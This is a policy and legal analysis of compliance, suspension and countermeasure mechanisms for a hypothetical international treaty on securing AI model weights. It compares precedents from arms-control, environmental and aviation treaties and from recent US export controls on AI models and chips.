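The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has an Implementation Committee of ten states. The committee looks for the cause of a compliance problem and recommends to the meeting of all the parties how to respond. The parties' list of possible responses starts with money and technical help, followed by a formal caution and then suspension of rights such as trade in the controlled chemicals.

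Russia's case is the best known. In 1995 Russia warned that it could not stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the deadline of 1 January 1996. That December the parties restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and backed international funding for its phase-out, on condition that it reported its progress. Russia objected to the restriction, but the other parties adopted the decision anyway. Donor governments later helped pay to close the Russian factories, which stopped making CFCs in December 2000, nearly five years late.

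The parties had some influence because Russia wanted money they controlled. A wealthy state with a frontier laboratory doesn't need a grant to close two audit findings, but a state that hosts foreign-owned data centres and has few security specialists might want one, and might report its own weaknesses to get it.

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement on climate change creates a committee that must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". No party can bring a case against another. The committee may act on its own initiative when, for example, a state has failed to submit its national climate plan, but it may not judge whether the plan is good enough. A similar committee could ask A why it had not filed its laboratory's audit certificate, but it could not judge whether the laboratory was secure, and B could not ask it to investigate.

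### Councils that can refer a case to the Security Council

The IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22. No state has a veto on the board, and abstentions do not count, so a finding can pass with fewer than half of the seats in favour. The agency can then withdraw its technical help or suspend a state's membership privileges, but it depends on the Security Council to impose sanctions that bind other governments.

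The OPCW is modelled on the IAEA but has more powers. Any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another party's territory. The inspection may begin within 12 hours of notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse it. It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Yet in more than 25 years no party appears to have requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because governments fear being wrong in public or having to accept an inspection in return.

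Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, but kept using chemical weapons. In April 2020 OPCW investigators attributed three attacks in 2017 to its air force. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the sites involved, but Syria did not. In April 2021 the conference of all the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and to stand for the Executive Council.

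Syria's suspension had little visible effect. Wasil and colleagues described the case in 2024 as largely unresolved, and blamed Russia's vetoes in the Security Council and the OPCW's limited means. Serious cooperation began only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad that December. Losing its vote at the OPCW meant very little to a government fighting for survival. Losing a vote on a council might matter more to a state that hosts AI laboratories if that council also set the security standards the laboratories had to meet.

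States can also punish another state by voting against it in elections to a treaty body's council, without having to prove a breach. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council this way in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

### Commissions with two members

The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow had no judge. Under START I, diplomats, officers and technical experts from both sides met several times a year in a confidential commission, which decided everything by consensus, and they settled their disputes over that treaty. New START, which took effect in 2011, had a similar commission, but Russia stopped attending after October 2021. In January 2023 the US State Department formally reported to Congress that Russia was not complying, and Russia suspended its participation the next month.

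A commission of this kind works for questions that both sides want answered, such as whether a temporary software fix counts as closing an audit finding. It cannot decide a question that either side wants to leave open. The United States and China would probably still prefer it to a council on which other governments could outvote them.

### The finding against Iran

Iran is the fullest recent example of a treaty body's governing board and the UN Security Council acting together. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, and the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, then lifted them under a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits.

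On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The finding concerned old traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. According to the text reported by Kyabram Free Press, Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" to cooperate with the investigation were themselves non-compliance. The board therefore did not have to prove that Iran was building a bomb. A weight-security treaty could similarly make it a breach to leave questions about an audit unanswered, which is far easier to prove than a theft.

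Iran replied the same day that it would open a new enrichment site "in a secure location" (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Because of the attacks, we can't know how Iran would have responded to the finding alone.

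The board did not report Iran to the Security Council that June. Doing so required a separate resolution (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*), and Russia and China could have vetoed new sanctions anyway. Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 deal instead, because its negotiators had planned for a veto.

### How the snapback reverses the veto

A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto, so a single permanent member can block new sanctions against an ally.

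The negotiators of the 2015 deal reversed this with a procedure called snapback, which the Security Council wrote into resolution 2231. Security Council Report (2025) describes two stages. A participant that accuses another of "significant non-performance" first takes the complaint to the deal's own dispute process, which has up to 35 days to settle it. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, which then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the resolution fails, all the earlier sanctions return.

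The veto therefore works against the accused state. Even if the other 14 members had wanted to keep Iran's sanctions relief, Britain alone could have ended it by voting no. Russia and China could not have used their vetoes to preserve it, because the sanctions returned by default.

The three European governments started the 30-day period on 28 August 2025, as Nichols (2025) reported for Reuters. South Korea, which held the presidency of the Security Council in September, introduced the required draft on 8 September. On 19 September, only four members voted to continue sanctions relief, five short of the minimum. Russia and China then proposed to extend the deal's term by six months, to 18 April 2026. That draft failed on 26 September, when the same four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted for it and nine voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails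 to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned the next day, New York time.

Russia and China refused to recognise the result, arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute process. The Europeans replied that they had begun that process in 2020. Russia's representative had already told the Security Council that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" for the snapback, as recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that the two governments also argue that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the whole mechanism ended with it.

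### Sanctions that two powers do not accept

No state could veto the snapback that restored the sanctions, but permanent members could veto the further votes needed to enforce them. In September 2026 the United States asked the Security Council to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the draft (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The United States now wants to form a monitoring panel outside the UN, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Its ambassador also said the United States had information that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft in late 2025.

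In November 2025 the IAEA's board passed a resolution that led Iran to cancel an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador as responding that the war made safe access "materially impossible". The Security Council discussed the case in late October, and IAEA director general Rafael Grossi again asked for access. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* describes the referral as largely symbolic.

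The majority against Iran grew from 19 votes to 23 in fifteen months, while the agency lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The war explains much of this. The board's procedure was much the same for the 2006 referral, but that one produced sanctions because Russia and China supported it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls action by the Security Council unlikely now that both countries are opposed.

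A weight-security treaty could borrow the reversed vote used in the Iran nuclear deal's snapback. Suppose the parties gave one another easier access to advanced AI chips, and this benefit ended sixty days after a complaint unless the treaty's council voted to continue it. The accused state's allies could not then protect that state by blocking a decision. However, Iran accepted the snapback because it badly wanted relief from sanctions already in force, and Russia and China were accepting a mechanism that applied to Iran, not to them. Under a weight-security treaty, the United States and China would each have to let a rival end the benefits they receive. Neither seems likely to do so unless the benefit is small.

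### The aviation council and flight MH17

The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 36 member governments and can act almost as a court. On 17 July 2014, a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. In March 2022, Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the council under the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which prohibits using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia withdrew in 2024, but the council continued without it.

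In May 2025 the council agreed that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law", in ICAO's words. It issued its reasoned decision on 30 June. The French Foreign Ministry noted that the council had never gone so far in such a case.

Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025, according to ASIL. It contests the decision "on all grounds", including jurisdiction and the facts (Associated Press, *Russia appeals global aviation agency’s decision blaming it for downing MH17*, 2025). It also argues in its application that the convention does not apply in armed conflict (The Moscow Times, 2025). The court appears to have issued no judgment as of December 2026. Qatar's neighbours brought the last appeals from this council, over their closure of airspace. The court took two years to decide them, although they concerned only jurisdiction.

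Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, an appeal suspends a decision of this kind until the court rules. The finding that Australia and the Netherlands won against Russia therefore has no legal effect for now, more than eleven years after the attack. A weight-security treaty should avoid that rule, because a council's order that A disconnect a vulnerable server would be useless if A could suspend it for two years by appealing.

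The convention has two features worth copying. A government cannot vote in its own case, and disputes can be appealed to the ICJ even when a party has never accepted the court's jurisdiction in general, as Russia has not. A host state that refused to sign an ordinary disputes clause might accept a council whose decisions can be appealed, because the appeal would also protect it against a hostile majority.

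### Article XI of MIRI's draft

MIRI's proposed treaty against superintelligence has a compliance procedure designed for AI. One version of the treaty is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other is the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues. Both contain the same Article XI but assign the compliance decision to very different councils.

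Any party may raise a concern about another's compliance. Article XI gives the party in question 36 hours from receiving the concern to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the party that raised the concern can take the matter to the Executive Council and request a challenge inspection. Once the inspection is approved, the inspected party has 24 hours to open the site.

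If the Executive Council finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring or restrictions on AI activities, require the state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It may also recommend "protective actions" under Article XII, which can include sabotage and military strikes.

The deadlines are ambitious. Scher and colleagues adapted them from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification, and shortened the period because software spreads quickly. They hope that a fast procedure will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting alone. But the deadlines bind only the accused state, and Article XI sets none for the Executive Council's decision. In Iran's case, most of the delay came after the questions were asked, and the board did not find Iran non-compliant until six years after its first failures.

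In the website version, the Executive Council has 15 seats, five of them reserved for the permanent members of the Security Council. It approves inspections and measures by majority vote, with no vetoes, so eight members could order the United States or China to give up AI chips. None of the older bodies has comparable power over a major state. The IAEA's board can outvote Russia and China, as it did over Iran, but it can then only refer the case to the Security Council, where both have a veto. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept majority rule without a veto. Other parties could not vote a permanent member off the council, as OPCW members did with Russia, because its seat is reserved. The draft also doesn't bar members from voting in their own cases.

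Scher and colleagues start with a council of only the United States and China, which can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus. This is more realistic, but either government could block an inspection of its own laboratories, as in a two-party commission. To compensate, their proposal lets each power use its own intelligence services to verify the other's conduct, and requires the agreement's technical staff to pass everything they learn to both governments unfiltered.

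That last rule may be reasonable for counting chips, but it would be dangerous for security audits, because an audit report from A's laboratory would go straight to the government with the most interest in stealing from it. This problem does not arise in the draft, which contains no duty to guard weights. The measures also fit poorly. Extra monitoring could help with an unresolved audit finding, but giving up hardware would not resolve it.

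### Seeing the audits without exposing the defences

A weight-security body would need access to the documents a thief wants most. The IAEA has to protect the commercial secrets it learns, and its staff can face penalties for leaks. But confidentiality rules offer weak protection when some governments on the council employ the most likely thieves. The United States rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 partly because of worries about proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues.

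The Chemical Weapons Convention's partial answer is managed access. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer their concerns by other means. The treaty body's security engineers could read an audit report inside A's laboratory on similar terms, without taking a copy, and test a sample of the problems to see whether the laboratory had fixed them.

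The council would need only a few facts about each finding: the date, a severity grade, the deadline, and whether the engineers had confirmed the repair. Even these could help an attacker, because C could learn from them that a severe weakness remained open and roughly how much time was left to find it. The engineers should therefore keep the entry to themselves until the deadline has passed. The choice of engineers matters a great deal, as does the choice of a neutral expert in an arbitration. MIRI's draft requires the inspected party to approve the inspectors, so A could reject one team after another. It would be safer for the states to agree on a list in advance and let each strike out a few names.

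### Deadlines, and when to go public

The body needs separate deadlines for weaknesses and thefts. Weaknesses should be handled with some patience and secrecy, but every party should be warned of a theft immediately, perhaps within 72 hours, without a private stage first.

The parties could agree on a fixed schedule for handling a weakness. If auditors recorded it on day 0 and A had 90 days to close it, the engineers would ask for an explanation on day 91 and report privately to A's government by day 110. If A closed the weakness on day 120, only its government and the engineers would ever know of the delay. If it was still open on day 140, all the parties would learn that A was in breach, but not the technical details. A public finding would follow only after the repair, or on day 200 at the latest.

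The private stage gives a government a chance to comply without appearing to give in. START I's confidential commission resolved the treaty's disputes, while Iran responded to two of the board's public resolutions with a new enrichment site and a cancelled agreement. These cases differ in too many ways to prove that secrecy works. Secrecy can also help a government hide a problem, so each private stage should end automatically. The dates above are arbitrary, and engineers might well shorten them for a weakness that someone was already exploiting.

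The technical standard behind the audits would also need regular updates. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, every change requires consensus, and Russia has used this to obstruct updates to the control lists. Under MIRI's website version, the director general can change some technical thresholds immediately for thirty days, and the council then decides whether to confirm the change. A weight-security treaty could update its security standards the same way.

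### Votes by states with rival laboratories

The IAEA and the OPCW both reserve council seats for states with advanced industries, because those states have the expertise and would be unlikely to join without a say. On a weight-security council with similar seats, states with advanced AI industries would be judging their competitors. A rival of A might support a finding against it because expensive repairs would delay A's next model. Governments that depend on A's models might oppose the finding even if the evidence were clear.

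One remedy is to leave the council as little as possible to decide. The engineers could determine whether A had met its deadline, and their conclusion would stand unless three-quarters of the council voted to reject it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the same majority to block a challenge inspection. On a council of 15 in which A could not vote, A would need 11 of the other 14 members to overturn the conclusion. The World Trade Organization goes further, because a dispute panel's report stands unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject it.

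The council would still have to choose the consequences, and the United States and China would almost certainly insist on consensus or a veto for that decision. But the engineers' conclusion would give B official confirmation it otherwise lacks that A left the two findings unresolved. B could take that confirmation to a tribunal without revealing its spies, or use it to justify measures of its own.

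## Suspending cooperation or the treaty itself

B does not need a court or a treaty council to stop cooperating with A. It could end an exchange of intelligence, hold back a shipment of AI chips, or announce that it is suspending the treaty. These steps have different legal conditions, though news reports might call them all a suspension, and B could be in breach itself if it chose the wrong one.

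### Three legal grounds

| What B does | Must A have broken a duty? | What B must do first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends voluntary cooperation (retorsion) | No | Check that no other agreement requires the cooperation | B stops sending A its reports on hackers' methods |
| Uses a suspension clause in an agreement | Only if the clause makes that a condition | Follow the steps in the clause | B holds back chips because A missed a repair deadline |
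| Suspends the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | Yes, and the breach must be material | Notify the other parties in writing and normally wait three months | B stops admitting A's inspectors |

Retorsion is the simplest option because it consists of unfriendly acts that break no legal obligation. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ did not find the United States in breach for cutting off economic aid, which was voluntary. But it held that the American trade embargo of May 1985 violated the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship. B should therefore check its trade, investment and defence agreements with A before it cuts anything off. An export ban on chips, for example, might break trade rules unless a security exception covered it.

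### Suspension for a material breach

Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the rules on suspending a treaty because of a breach. The United States never ratified the Convention, but the ICJ treats Article 60 as largely a statement of customary law.

A material breach is a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of an essential provision, and the wording does not require the violation to be large. In a weight-security treaty, the deadline for repairing audit findings would probably count as essential, but the date for filing an annual report would not. A tribunal might still hesitate to find a material breach if a repair was only a week late. In 2011 the ICJ rejected Greece's attempt to rely on Article 60 against what is now North Macedonia, whose one proven breach was the use of a disputed symbol. Greece had also failed to show that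 its own action, some four years later, was a response to that breach, so B should act promptly and state its reason.

If only A and B are parties, B may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. A treaty with many parties allows less:

- All the other parties may suspend or end the treaty if they agree unanimously, either towards A alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects, as B is here, may suspend the treaty between itself and A, but may not end it.
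- Any other party, such as D, may suspend the treaty for itself only if A's breach radically changes every party's position, which is as hard to show here as in a claim for reparation.

The Convention's procedure is slow. B must tell the other parties in writing what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objected in that time, B could suspend the treaty, but A would almost certainly object. The two governments would then have to seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months either could start non-binding conciliation. Even conciliation may be unavailable, since China and Russia have opted out of the Convention's article on disputes. It is unclear whether B could suspend the treaty while the dispute was unresolved, and A would argue that doing so was a breach.

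In May 1992, Hungary gave Czechoslovakia six days' notice that it was ending their treaty on the Danube dams. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the ICJ held that this was premature, partly because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the river and so had not yet broken the treaty. Likewise, if A has ninety days to close its audit findings, B cannot suspend on day 60 merely because it expects A to miss the deadline.

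Suspending a treaty does not remove its disputes clause. After a hijacking in 1971, India barred Pakistani aircraft from its airspace and argued that its aviation agreements with Pakistan were no longer in operation. The ICJ held in 1972 that a state cannot avoid a disputes procedure merely by declaring the treaty suspended. B could therefore suspend part of the weights treaty and still sue under it, and A could not avoid the case by announcing its own suspension.

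### Why B should keep guarding its own models

Reciprocal suspension suits treaties whose benefits pass between pairs of states. If A closes its airports to B's airlines, B can close its own to A's, with little effect on other countries. B cannot target A in the same way by relaxing its own security, because a thief who copies a model from B's laboratory may use it against A, B or a third state.

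Suppose ten states, including A and B, host frontier laboratories. Each has a 5 per cent chance of losing a model in a given year if it guards its models properly and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model leaks is about 40 per cent when all ten are careful and 50 per cent when only A is careless. It would rise to 58 per cent if B relaxed its security in response, and to 89 per cent if all ten did so. These probabilities are invented, but each careless state would add to the risk under any figures in which guarding makes theft less likely. A also has little reason to fear B's threat to relax its security, because carrying it out would put the trade secrets of B's own developers at risk.

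Matching a breach makes more sense when the treaty limits AI training. If A trains a model above the agreed limit, B may want to do the same so as not to fall behind, though that would be dangerous. B would gain no similar advantage by making its own weights as easy to steal as A's.

Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from responding to a breach by suspending provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. That exception is unlikely to cover a treaty on model weights, but the drafters could write a similar one. It would let parties suspend visits, exchanges of information and supplies after a material breach, but not their duties to protect their own weights and to warn others of a theft.

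### What B could withhold instead

B would do best to suspend something that A wants, that B can later restore, and whose loss would not make A's laboratory even easier to steal from. Chips, access to models, threat intelligence, joint research and hosting rights meet these conditions to very different degrees.

Withholding advanced chips gives the most influence to the few states that control a step in making them, such as the Netherlands with its lithography machines. But the chips A has already installed would keep working, so A would feel the pressure mainly when it wanted to expand its computing capacity. A state can cut off access to its models within hours, but in the hypothetical case A hosts the leading laboratory, so B probably depends on A's models more than A depends on B's.

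Withholding threat intelligence is easy but usually a mistake, because another theft becomes more likely if B stops telling A how C's hackers operate. B could cut intelligence on other subjects first. Ending joint research would hurt A less than losing chips would, but it makes sense if B's researchers store valuable work on A's systems.

B could also withdraw hosting rights by forbidding its developers to keep weights in A's data centres. This would protect the models directly, because thieves could no longer copy them from A's servers. It could also be costly for a state that has built data centres for foreign tenants, as some Gulf states have, but it would have much less effect on a state like A, whose laboratory is domestic.

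### Cut-off clauses in nuclear agreements

American nuclear cooperation agreements show how a supplier can reserve the right to stop cooperating. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, as Congress amended it in 1978, a partner must guarantee adequate physical security for the nuclear material it receives. The United States must normally also keep the right to demand the return of what it supplied if a partner that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. It appears never to have enforced that right.

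The 2008 agreement with India has a more gradual procedure. Either side may end it on a year's notice, and may stop cooperating sooner if consultations fail to settle the problem. The parties must also consider whether a changed security environment led to the dispute.

Suppliers had already cut off nuclear cooperation with India. Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days of India's first nuclear test in May 1974 and ended it two years later. The United States had promised in a 1963 agreement to fuel the Tarapur power station, but the 1978 law required India to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors before exports could continue. India refused and complained that the United States was breaking its promise. France took over the fuel supply in the early 1980s, and India went on to build reactors of the Canadian type by itself. The withdrawals slowed India's nuclear programme but did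 not bring all its facilities under inspection.

The Tarapur dispute is a good reason to write the condition into the agreement from the start. If B sold A 100,000 chips in four equal shipments, the agreement could let B withhold the next 25,000 whenever engineers confirmed that a severe audit finding remained unresolved after its deadline. B would not have to prove a material breach or wait three months, because Article 60 lets the parties set their own rules. B could release the shipment as soon as A fixed the problem. Any right of return should cover only the chips.

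### The Fuchs case

The closest historical parallel to a leak of model weights is Klaus Fuchs's theft of atomic bomb designs. Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom British security officers had cleared, worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1944 to 1946 as a member of the British mission and passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

In early 1950, the United States, Britain and Canada were negotiating a closer nuclear partnership that could have given Britain American-made bombs. Congress had ended most sharing of nuclear information in 1946, and some American officials opposed restoring it. British police arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950, and the talks soon broke down. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later wrote that they did not recover during his time in office, which ended in January 1953. The talks already had powerful opponents, so the Fuchs case may have decided the outcome or only given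 those opponents a better argument.

The United States needed no legal ruling to refuse, because it owed Britain no new partnership. Its refusal had two results that matter for weights. Britain tightened its checks on officials and, partly to reassure Washington, introduced "positive vetting" in 1952, which required investigators to look into the backgrounds of people in sensitive posts. It also built a bomb without American help and tested it in October 1952. The United States resumed full cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The cut-off helped to improve security, but for eight years it kept the United States out of a British weapons programme that it might have shared in and influenced.

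### Russia's suspension of New START

Russia's suspension of the New START treaty in 2023 is the most recent case in which a major power claimed a material breach. The United States had already accused Russia of breaking the treaty, which capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and let each carry out 18 inspections a year. The two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection the next day, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

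President Vladimir Putin announced the suspension of New START on 21 February 2023, and Russia's foreign ministry accused the United States of material breach. The ministry alleged specific violations of the limits on weapons, but also complained that American policy towards Russia contradicted the principles in the treaty's preamble. The Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* points out that the treaty has no clause permitting suspension. Putin signed the law formalising his decision a week after announcing it, so Russia does not seem to have observed the three-month wait in the Vienna Convention.

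The United States replied that the suspension was invalid and that Russia remained bound. In March it withheld the data on its forces that it owed Russia twice a year. It then voluntarily published totals for its nuclear forces, and in June it stopped its daily notifications to Russia. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls the withholding of data and notifications lawful countermeasures, a separate legal ground that let Washington withhold its own performance without suspending the treaty. Neither government changed its position under the other's pressure, and no court or neutral body decided which was right.

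Both governments nevertheless said they would keep to the limits on weapons, which benefited both, while denying each other inspections and data. The parties to a weights treaty should do the same if they ever suspend it. But they would lose more, because monitoring a laboratory depends heavily on access, since satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether a developer has repaired its login system. Even for missiles, the State Department concluded that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to verify the warhead limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

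New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that both sides keep the limits for at least another year. In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry complains that Washington never formally answered, and concludes that neither party has any remaining obligation. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein mention a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

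Those six months ended in August without a new treaty. *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ, reports that on 20 October a Kremlin spokesman called the situation extremely dangerous and urged a return to talks. The treaty would have expired even without the suspension, since the parties could not extend it again. But because of the suspension, there had been no inspections for years when the limits ended, and the two governments had no working arrangement to build on.

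If B had learned of the audit findings by spying on the laboratory, A might copy Russia's approach by calling that espionage a material breach and shutting out the treaty's auditors. A treaty could prevent this by requiring audits to continue until a tribunal or the treaty's council has ruled on the accusation.

### How quickly access to a model can end

In June 2026 the United States showed that a government can cut off foreign users' access to a frontier model within a day. Anthropic, a US developer, had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence to provide them to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

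Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone late that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for certain US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

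By Anthropic's account, the government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The order did not respond to a theft or to another state's breach of a weight-security duty. Anthropic trained an additional filter against the researchers' technique. It also maintained that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, though it had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small.

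The episode still shows what B could do if it hosted models that A's companies used. B would need domestic legal authority, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) raises the question of whether using a model on its developer's servers counts as an export at all. A request may also be enough. Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

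A more selective order would harm fewer people, but companies could evade it more easily. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. If B barred only customers located in A, A's companies could similarly buy access through a subsidiary elsewhere. To prevent this, developers would have to find out who owned their customers before any crisis. Even then, restricting access to developers' services would not affect a stolen copy of the weights.

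### Chips in third countries

Cutting off computing power takes longer. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule, effective 19 November, aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to computing power above a threshold. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), from The Vanguard USA, reports that the threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

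The rule also covers chips already installed in data centres. Operators already providing such access have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The test includes the location of a customer's ultimate parent company, so using a Singapore subsidiary does not avoid it. The United States also introduced licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it fears that dealers will divert chips from these countries to China. It exempted customers with US headquarters that meet reporting requirements.

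This rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from using American chips, so it was not a response to a breach of a weight-security duty either. It also repealed an American export control on model weights, which was part of a January 2025 regulation that the government had never enforced.

Its treatment of the five countries, however, resembles a penalty for poor diligence by a host state. Officials considering a licence will look at how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. Washington may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. B could apply the same test to security by making chip exports to A easier once A had resolved its audit findings. B would not need a treaty to do this, although A might challenge it under trade rules.

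A state's domestic legal basis for cutting off remote access to computing power may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. If B plans a similar cut-off against A, it should pass the necessary law in advance, because a court might otherwise lift the restriction before A has changed anything.

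### What a cut-off costs B

A suspension would also harm B's own companies. Anthropic lost sales of its newest models in June, and its American customers lost access to them even though the controls **applied** only to foreigners. The controls ended just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*. Customers who need a reliable supplier may therefore have an alternative, and they could remember the interruption long after access returns.

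Chip makers face the same problem over a longer period. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* predict that the November rule could hurt American sales and will not stop China's progress in AI. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, so this is partly a political message, and the rule is too new for anyone to measure its effect. But Britain's bomb and India's reactors show that a capable state may respond to a cut-off by building its own supply. If A does this and no longer needs B's chips, B loses the ability to pressure A by threatening to withhold them.

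A may also retaliate. The day after the United States released the November rule, China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The ministry used "countermeasures" in its everyday sense and did not claim to meet the legal conditions for them.

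Finally, B may give up the pressure in exchange for something unrelated to security. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended that extension for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). If B's trade negotiators could restore A's chip supply in return for lower tariffs, A would have less reason to fix its laboratory's security. B could guard against this by requiring in law that independent engineers confirm the fixes before supplies resume.

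## Countermeasures and their limits

B can withhold intelligence, joint research or future chip sales from A without breaking any promise. If that does not persuade A to comply, B may consider withholding something it owes, such as a tariff cut under a trade agreement. This would normally breach B's own obligations, but Articles 49 to 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility excuse it as a countermeasure if B meets certain conditions. Unlike the suspension of a treaty under the Vienna Convention, a countermeasure leaves the obligation in force, and B must resume performing it once A complies.

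The conditions are strict because B acts before any judge has examined its case. In its commentary, which *Countermeasures* reprints with later rulings, the International Law Commission warns that countermeasures are open to abuse, especially between states of unequal power.

### Two cases that set the tests

The first leading case was a dispute over a change of planes. In a 1960 exchange of routes, France let American airlines fly from the US west coast to Paris through London, and the United States let French airlines fly to Los Angeles through Montreal. In 1978 Pan American announced that its Paris passengers would transfer to a smaller plane in London. France objected that the two countries' 1946 aviation agreement did not allow this, according to IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016). In May French police kept passengers from leaving a Pan American plane in Paris, and the US aviation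 authority ordered a halt to Air France's Los Angeles flights for as long as France blocked the American service. The day before the halt was due to begin, the two governments agreed to arbitrate. In December the tribunal upheld the American response. The United Nations published the award as *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement*.

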